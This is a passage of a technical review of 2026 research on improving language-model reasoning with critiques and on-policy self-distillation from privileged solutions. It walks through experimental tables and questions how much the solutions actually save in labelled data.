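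Measuring the value of written feedback requires separating it from the benefit of a second attempt. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without the user's comment. On naturalistic data, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. Comparing the large model's revisions only with its first attempts would have greatly overstated the comment's 19-point benefit.

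### Critique-GRPO

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the transfer eluder dimension to explain why critiques help language models learn to reason. Its method, Critique-GRPO, extends GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Critique-GRPO then has the model use critiques to revise its failed attempts, and adds one revision to the seven original attempts.

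Training used 4,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of test problems, which the models solved without critiques. Dr. GRPO is a corrected version of GRPO.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO: "incorrect" only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO: "incorrect" and the final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
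| Critique-GRPO: step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that a learner with only rewards has to search through about S^L solutions. A critique that locates the first error reduces this to SL, and one that also corrects the error reduces it to L. The critique that contains only the word "incorrect" is a useful control because it just restates the reward, and by their analysis it leaves the worst case at S^L. On both models, this critique still produced over 40% of the full method's gain over Dr. GRPO. That part of the gain probably comes from the second attempt and the changes to training.

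With the parts of the method added one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B, one random critique-guided revision improved accuracy by 0.6 points, and preferring correct revisions added another 0.7. Giving more weight to unlikely words in the revisions added 3.1.

The content of the critiques also matters. After ordinary GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of the training problems. It solved 55% of these with step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o, compared with 7% when the feedback was only that its solution was wrong. But the sample critique that Zhang and colleagues print also explains the correct approach and gives the final answer, so the model may have succeeded by following a solution it was given rather than by using information about where it went wrong.

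Reversing the verdicts in the critiques harmed training, but this doesn't show which part of a correct critique helps. A better test of the paper's explanation would compare training on critiques that only locate the first error with training on critiques that also correct it, especially for solutions of different lengths. Lengthening the critiques from about 683 to 2,079 tokens lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 46.0%, perhaps because the important points were harder to find. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques, so using a stronger critic added almost nothing to accuracy.

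The theory also concerns the search for a solution to one problem, while the table measures accuracy on new problems. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of success rates assumes far more than SL attempts (SL is 1,000 for ten steps with 100 options each), but the model makes at most seven revisions each time it is given a problem. A trained language model also does not search blindly, since Qwen2.5-7B could solve 71% of the training problems within four attempts after training with GRPO alone. Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, that a correct revision provides something to learn from when every ordinary attempt has failed.

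On a related model, Critique-GRPO trained on 4,000 problems beat three methods trained on 46,000 in six of the seven tests they share. The other methods may not have needed that many problems, because ordinary GRPO's accuracy hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues increased its training set from 4,000 to 32,000. The elevenfold difference in labelled problems may therefore overstate the saving. To measure the saving, Zhang and colleagues would have to train with and without critiques on sets of several smaller sizes, where extra labels still improve accuracy.

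## Language models that learn from solutions shown only to their teacher

Somebody has to write a new critique for every attempt, but one worked solution can serve for all attempts at a problem. On-policy self-distillation uses such solutions without having the model copy them. Instead, a second copy of the model reads the solution and scores the first copy's attempt token by token, a token being a word or part of one. Each round of training has three steps:

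1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model from before training, receives the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. At every position in the attempt, it calculates a probability for each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's own probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.

For an attempt of T tokens, the loss is

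(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v)·log(qₜ(v)/pₜ(v)),

where pₜ(v) is the student's probability for token v at position t and qₜ(v) is the teacher's. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero only when they agree. Suppose the student gives "so" and "wait" 50% each, while the teacher, which has seen where the argument leads, gives "so" 90%. The inner sum is 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, or 0.37, and reducing it makes "so" more likely.

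In generalised distillation the inputs are fixed, but here they are the student's own attempts, which is what "on-policy" means. The student therefore gets corrections at points it reaches itself, one for every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one reward for the whole attempt. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original version of the method, by Siyan Zhao and colleagues, matched or exceeded GRPO while generating far fewer tokens during training.

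### Agents that learn from a stronger model's actions

Companies that sell access to the strongest language models often hide the reasoning, so customers see only what the models do. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked whether these actions are enough to train a smaller model. They recorded successful runs of DeepSeek V3.1 and showed the teacher only the actions, or hints based on them. The student had 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks in trip planning, and 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks in customer service for an online shop. It was also tested on 50 airline customer service tasks, for which it had no training.

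In their version of on-policy self-distillation, the student maximises a reward for completing the task minus a penalty for diverging from the teacher. The teacher shares the student's current weights instead of staying frozen. They also introduced π-Distill, in which the teacher uses the privileged information to write the attempts, and both teacher and student learn from them. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that Qwen3-8B completed, averaged over three runs.

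| Training method | Trips | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Imitating actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| Imitating actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| π-Distill, training teacher and student equally | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |

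Plain reinforcement learning is the right baseline because it uses the same reward without privileged information. On-policy self-distillation beat it by 10.0 points on the trip tasks and 3.4 points on the shop tasks. With Qwen3-4B, the advantages were 4.7 and 7.9 points, respectively. A third model, based on Llama, had to learn by imitation first, after which self-distillation did about as well as reinforcement learning. The airline results varied widely between runs.

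These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Penaloza and colleagues report the best configuration of each method and tried the privileged methods with up to three forms of information. These were the complete actions, the names of the tools without their inputs, and hints that the model wrote from a successful run. On-policy self-distillation generally worked best with the complete actions, but with Qwen3-8B in the shop they worked worst. On seven sets of search questions unrelated to the training tasks, self-distillation improved Qwen3-8B but made Qwen3-4B significantly worse.

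### Taking the solution away

One control is to train the student the same way with a teacher that sees only the problem. If teacher and student start out identical, the loss is zero and the student learns nothing. But in many experiments they differ, because Qwen3 models have two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning in a separate block before it answers. In direct mode, it skips this block but can still show some working. A common setup has the student answer in direct mode and the teacher score those answers in thinking mode, so the student may learn something even from a teacher that has never seen the solution.

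*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* measures how much privileged information helps. For each of 5,319 mathematics problems, the researchers prepared six versions of the reference with the same final answer. They used 1,536 of the problems for training. The table shows how much 100 training steps raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on new problems in thinking mode. The results for the gist, key points and summary come from one training run each, and the others from three or four.

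| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average length (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| The answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The gist of the method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key points | 284 | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| The full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain appeared without any reference. The polished solution added 1.30 points, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.41. But with six versions to compare, the chance that at least one such interval excludes zero by luck can be up to about 26%, and this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

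The evidence that the trace contributes is clearer in SmolLM3-3B, which is from a different model family. After 50 steps, students whose teacher saw the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than those whose teacher saw no reference. After 100 steps, all the students were worse than the untrained model, but those whose teacher saw the full trace had declined less.

The content of the reference also made some difference for Qwen. Replacing the polished solution or the key points with text of the same length about another problem lowered scores by about 2 points, with one run for each replacement. The results also depend on how the student answers. In direct mode, Qwen students trained without a reference beat those trained with the full trace by 10.8 points, but they also wrote longer answers. When the researchers graded only the first 4,000 or so tokens, the students trained with the full trace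 scored higher.

The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. The training may therefore make an existing ability easier to use.

### What the thinking mode contributes

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's and student's modes separately and always showed the teacher the full solution. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems for three sizes of Qwen3.

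| Student in training | Teacher | Student in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Thinking | Direct | 15.8% | 19.6% |
| Direct | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| Direct | Direct | Direct | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| Thinking | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5% | 50.7% |
| Thinking | Direct | Thinking | 53.5% | 36.6% |
| Thinking | Direct | Direct | 15.8% | 14.0% |

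Only a thinking teacher paired with a direct student produced a gain. In thinking mode, this combination reached 56.2% with the solution and 55.4% without it. The improvement in direct mode is also small compared with the effect of turning on thinking mode, which raises the untrained model from 15.8% to 53.5%.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested the same combination on 3,200 training problems, with three runs per condition. In direct mode, on five sets of competition problems, students whose teachers saw the solution were ahead by 1 to 2 points after 20 steps. After 100 steps, they were behind students whose teachers saw only the problem, by 1.36 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.21 at 4 billion and 8.60 at 8 billion. The interval for the smallest model includes zero. In thinking mode, the differences were small and went both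 ways.

Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern "reasoning arbitrage", because the model's thinking mode teaches its direct mode. They haven't established how it works.

### Where the solution's benefit is lost

Qiu and Agarwal also checked four stages that must succeed for the student to benefit from the solution. The teacher must be able to use the solution, the teacher's token scores must be useful to the student, the student must learn from them, and the student must then apply what it has learned without help.

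The teacher easily passed the first test. The next table gives success rates on two tasks. The first task used problems that the model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. For the second, the researchers cut off a student's attempt just after a mistake and had the teacher finish it.

| Task | What the teacher saw besides the problem | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard problem | Nothing | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
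| Solve a hard problem | Another problem's solution | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Solve a hard problem | The solution | 40.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| Recover from a mistake | Nothing | 48.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Recover from a mistake | Another problem's solution | 41.5 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Recover from a mistake | The solution | 74.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

A teacher with the solution can recover from a mistake without finding it, by following the solution from there. Even with the solution, the teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of faulty beginnings when asked whether an attempt was correct so far. Given a correct and a faulty beginning from the same attempt, it judged both correctly in 6.5% to 13.0% of cases, while random guessing would get 25%. Part of this shortfall comes from unreadable replies, which counted as wrong.

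The teacher's token scores were not much better for distinguishing good reasoning from bad. Access to the solution changed the scores at every model size, but in most settings the teacher diverged from the student about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. In another test, the student wrote four continuations from a point just before a mistake. For the smallest model, choosing the continuation that the teacher scored highest relative to the student, instead of the one the student scored highest, raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1%. It made no reliable difference for the two larger models.

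To test whether students learn from these scores, Qiu and Agarwal trained them about 16 times on the same problems. The chance of at least one success in eight direct attempts rose by 25 to 48 percentage points on problems the student had failed 12 times out of 12. But individual attempts still rarely succeeded. On a smaller set that two other language models had confirmed as failures in 16 attempts, the trained students got 3.2% to 7.2% of direct attempts right, compared with 61.7% to 78.2% in thinking mode. In four of six comparisons, a teacher that saw only the problem produced the larger gain in direct mode.

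The last test used corrections that the teacher wrote for the student's own mistakes. Students trained on them assigned higher probability to new corrections of the same kind. But when they had to continue from a mistake themselves, they recovered less often than students trained with ordinary self-distillation. Training on corrections alone also lowered competition scores below the untrained model's, by 7.25 points at 4B and 2.42 at 8B. The recovery test had only 25 questions at 4B and 20 at 8B, and the untrained models already got 86% to 92% right, so it could hardly have shown an improvement.

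One result does suggest that the solution helps. Purified OPSD, a variant by Zhanming Shen and colleagues, discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution and keeps its targets close to the untrained model. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with teacher and student both in thinking mode, where a teacher without the solution has nothing to teach. After 100 steps, the students scored 0.74 to 1.86 points higher than the untrained models, a gain that thinking mode can't explain, while ordinary self-distillation left them 1.92 to 3.57 points lower. Giving the teacher another problem's solution would show whether the solution has to match the problem.

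### Why an unrelated solution can work better

Ichihara and colleagues gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that this was neither a solution nor a hint for the current problem. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on three sets of 30 competition problems, with teacher and student both in direct mode.

| Test | Untrained | Correct solution | Another problem's solution |
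|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.5% | 45.0% | 55.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 11.8% | 16.2% | 25.6% |

When the teacher was shown solved physics problems instead of mathematics problems, accuracy fell and many answers repeated endlessly. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) found a similar advantage for unrelated solutions. Their Qwen3-8B student's average on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher saw the correct solution, and to 67.6% when it saw the solution to a different problem, with one training run for each condition.

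The thinking mode can't explain these large gains, because teacher and student both worked in direct mode, a combination in which Li and colleagues found no gain at all. A likely explanation comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, who examined a detail of the loss. To keep training stable, implementations usually cap each token's term, q(v)·log(q(v)/p(v)), at a small value. A term above the cap is constant, so it no longer pulls the student towards the teacher. Let Q be the teacher's total probability for all capped tokens. He and colleagues showed that the student then moves towards the probabilities

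- Q·p(v) for a capped token,
- q(v) + Q·p(v) for any other token.

In the example with "so" and "wait", the terms are 0.53 for "so" and −0.16 for "wait". A cap of 0.05 therefore affects only "so", and Q is 0.9. The target for "so" is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. This is below the student's 50%, so training makes "so" less likely even though the teacher gives it 90%.

This happens whenever tokens are capped. If the student gives the capped tokens a total probability of P, its target for them is Q·P, which is less than P. A cap close to zero applies to nearly every token that the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and the student moves away from the teacher.

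The measurements fit this account. In runs with a cap of 10⁻⁷, Qwen3-8B's divergence from its teacher grew during training, its answers lengthened from 5,800 to about 13,200 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.3% to 49.6%. Without a cap, students moved towards their teachers, wrote shorter answers and generally did worse. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. He and colleagues reason that a teacher that has seen the solution needs to explore less, so a student that moves away from it reasons at greater length. When they deliberately pushed Qwen3-8B away from the teacher, it reached 73.3%. It still reached 71.5% when the teacher's solutions were unrelated to the problems.

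The cap may also explain why results in direct mode conflict. Shrestha and Tessier set the cap at 10⁻⁷ and found large gains, while Li and colleagues set it at 0.05 and found none, although their training runs differed in other ways too. A very low cap could also account for an odd result reported by Ichihara and colleagues. With Qwen3-4B in direct mode, a teacher that saw only the problem should have changed almost nothing, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. If the teacher gives a token 51% and the student gives it 50%, a cap near zero sets the student's target at 25.5%, so training pushes the two copies strongly apart even though they barely differ.

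The title of the paper by He and colleagues claims more than their evidence supports. Training a student to move away from its teacher can't show what it would have learned by moving towards it. They also tested on only 30 problems with one random seed, and a stronger push away from the teacher made the answers so long that accuracy fell to zero.

### Hints, wrong solutions and the model's own attempts

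If a full solution adds little, a shorter hint may work as well. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with three kinds of hint that a large language model had derived from them. One named a method, another described the problem without suggesting a method, and the third gave only the problem's mathematical category. The teacher worked in thinking mode and the students practised in direct mode. The figures are each student's average accuracy across three competitions, using its best checkpoint on each.

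| What the teacher saw besides the problem | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Description | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points at 4B and 1.6 at 8B, but the full solution was best for the smallest model. Over three training runs, the category hint beat the full solution by an average of 1.0 points at 4B and 0.5 at 8B, and matched it at 1.7B. The category hint is about 18 tokens long, and the full solution is about 657. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates all the trained results. The comparison also lacks a student whose teacher was given no hint, so most of the improvement over the untrained model could come from the teacher's thinking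 mode.

Other results also suggest that the value of a solution depends on the model and the training data. Shrestha and Tessier found that solutions gave Qwen3-8B no consistent benefit with a thinking teacher. In training on competition-style mathematics, solutions improved three of the competition results for the 4B student and two for the 1.7B student. In training on science questions, the 1.7B student did better on all three science tests without solutions.

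The reference solution may not have to be correct. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) had a larger model write both correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. The table shows how many points accuracy changed for students with 4 billion parameters.

| Training method | Solutions | Text problems | Problems with images |
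|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | Correct | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Incorrect | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| Direct imitation | Correct | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Direct imitation | Incorrect | +0.56 | +0.93 |

An incorrect solution often shares most of its reasoning with a correct one. Correct and incorrect solutions pushed the student in nearly the same direction at most positions, with the largest difference near the final answer. The final answer rarely mattered because 69% of the student's attempts reached the 1,024-token limit before giving one. The incorrect solutions were also probably close to correct, because the larger model had solved each of these problems at least once.

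These results are better evidence than most that the teacher can pass on something specific to the problem. For problems with images, showing the teacher a solution to a different problem produced only about a quarter of its usual signal, and in a different direction. On test problems that the larger model could solve and the student originally could not, the student improved by 11.8 points when the teacher saw correct solutions and by 11.1 when it saw incorrect ones. The student didn't improve on problems that both could already solve. However, Radevski and colleagues did not train students using unrelated solutions, and measured only how those solutions affected the teacher's signal.

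The model can also supply the correct solution that its teacher reads. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Tan and Hong (2026) added self-distillation to GRPO. When some of the model's attempts at a problem succeeded and others failed, the teacher read the shortest correct attempt and scored the beginning of the longest wrong one. This method needs a correct final answer for each problem but no worked solution. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6% on three competitions, compared with 64.0% for GRPO alone and 64.8% for self-distillation from written solutions. For smaller models, written solutions worked better overall, perhaps because the models' own correct attempts were less reliable.

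### Accuracy gained and labels saved

All these experiments measure accuracy after a fixed amount of training on a fixed set of problems. For example, Tian and colleagues used 29,434 problems in every condition, and Shrestha and Tessier used 10,000 from each of their two main sources. Neither study shows how many solved problems a student without privileged information would need to reach the same accuracy. A 2-point advantage could equal the gain from a few hundred extra problems or from many thousands, depending on how quickly accuracy rises with more data.

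A teacher that sees only the problem uses no labels, neither solutions nor answers. If its students do as well as the students of a teacher that also sees solutions, the solutions have saved no labels, no matter how much both groups improve on the untrained model.

The experiment by Penaloza and colleagues comes closest to measuring a reduction in labelled examples. On the trip-planning tasks with Qwen3-8B, the privileged methods used one successful run for each of the 45 training tasks and outperformed the imitation baselines, which used all 1,986 successful runs. But the researchers had picked the shortest run for each task from the full collection, and every student that learned from rewards also needed a program to check its results.

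The theorems on privileged information say little about this kind of training because several of their assumptions fail:

- **Fixed examples.** The theorems assume independent examples from a fixed distribution, but here the text that the teacher scores changes as the student learns. The tests also use competition problems, which may differ systematically from the training problems.
- **A rule still to be found.** A pretrained model can already solve many of the test problems in thinking mode, so a higher score in direct mode may only mean that it uses this ability more often.
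- **Moving towards the teacher.** Theories of distillation assume that the student tries to match the teacher. With a capped loss, it can move the other way.
- **Seeing the steps.** The bounds based on chain-of-thought information assume that the learner sees correct steps. Here it sees only scores for its own words.

A learner with unlimited computing time could also usually work out the solution from the problem itself, like the discrete logarithms in the encryption example, so the solution can't reduce the number of labels it needs. Real students have limited computing time, and no one has yet proved how many labels a hidden solution can save them.
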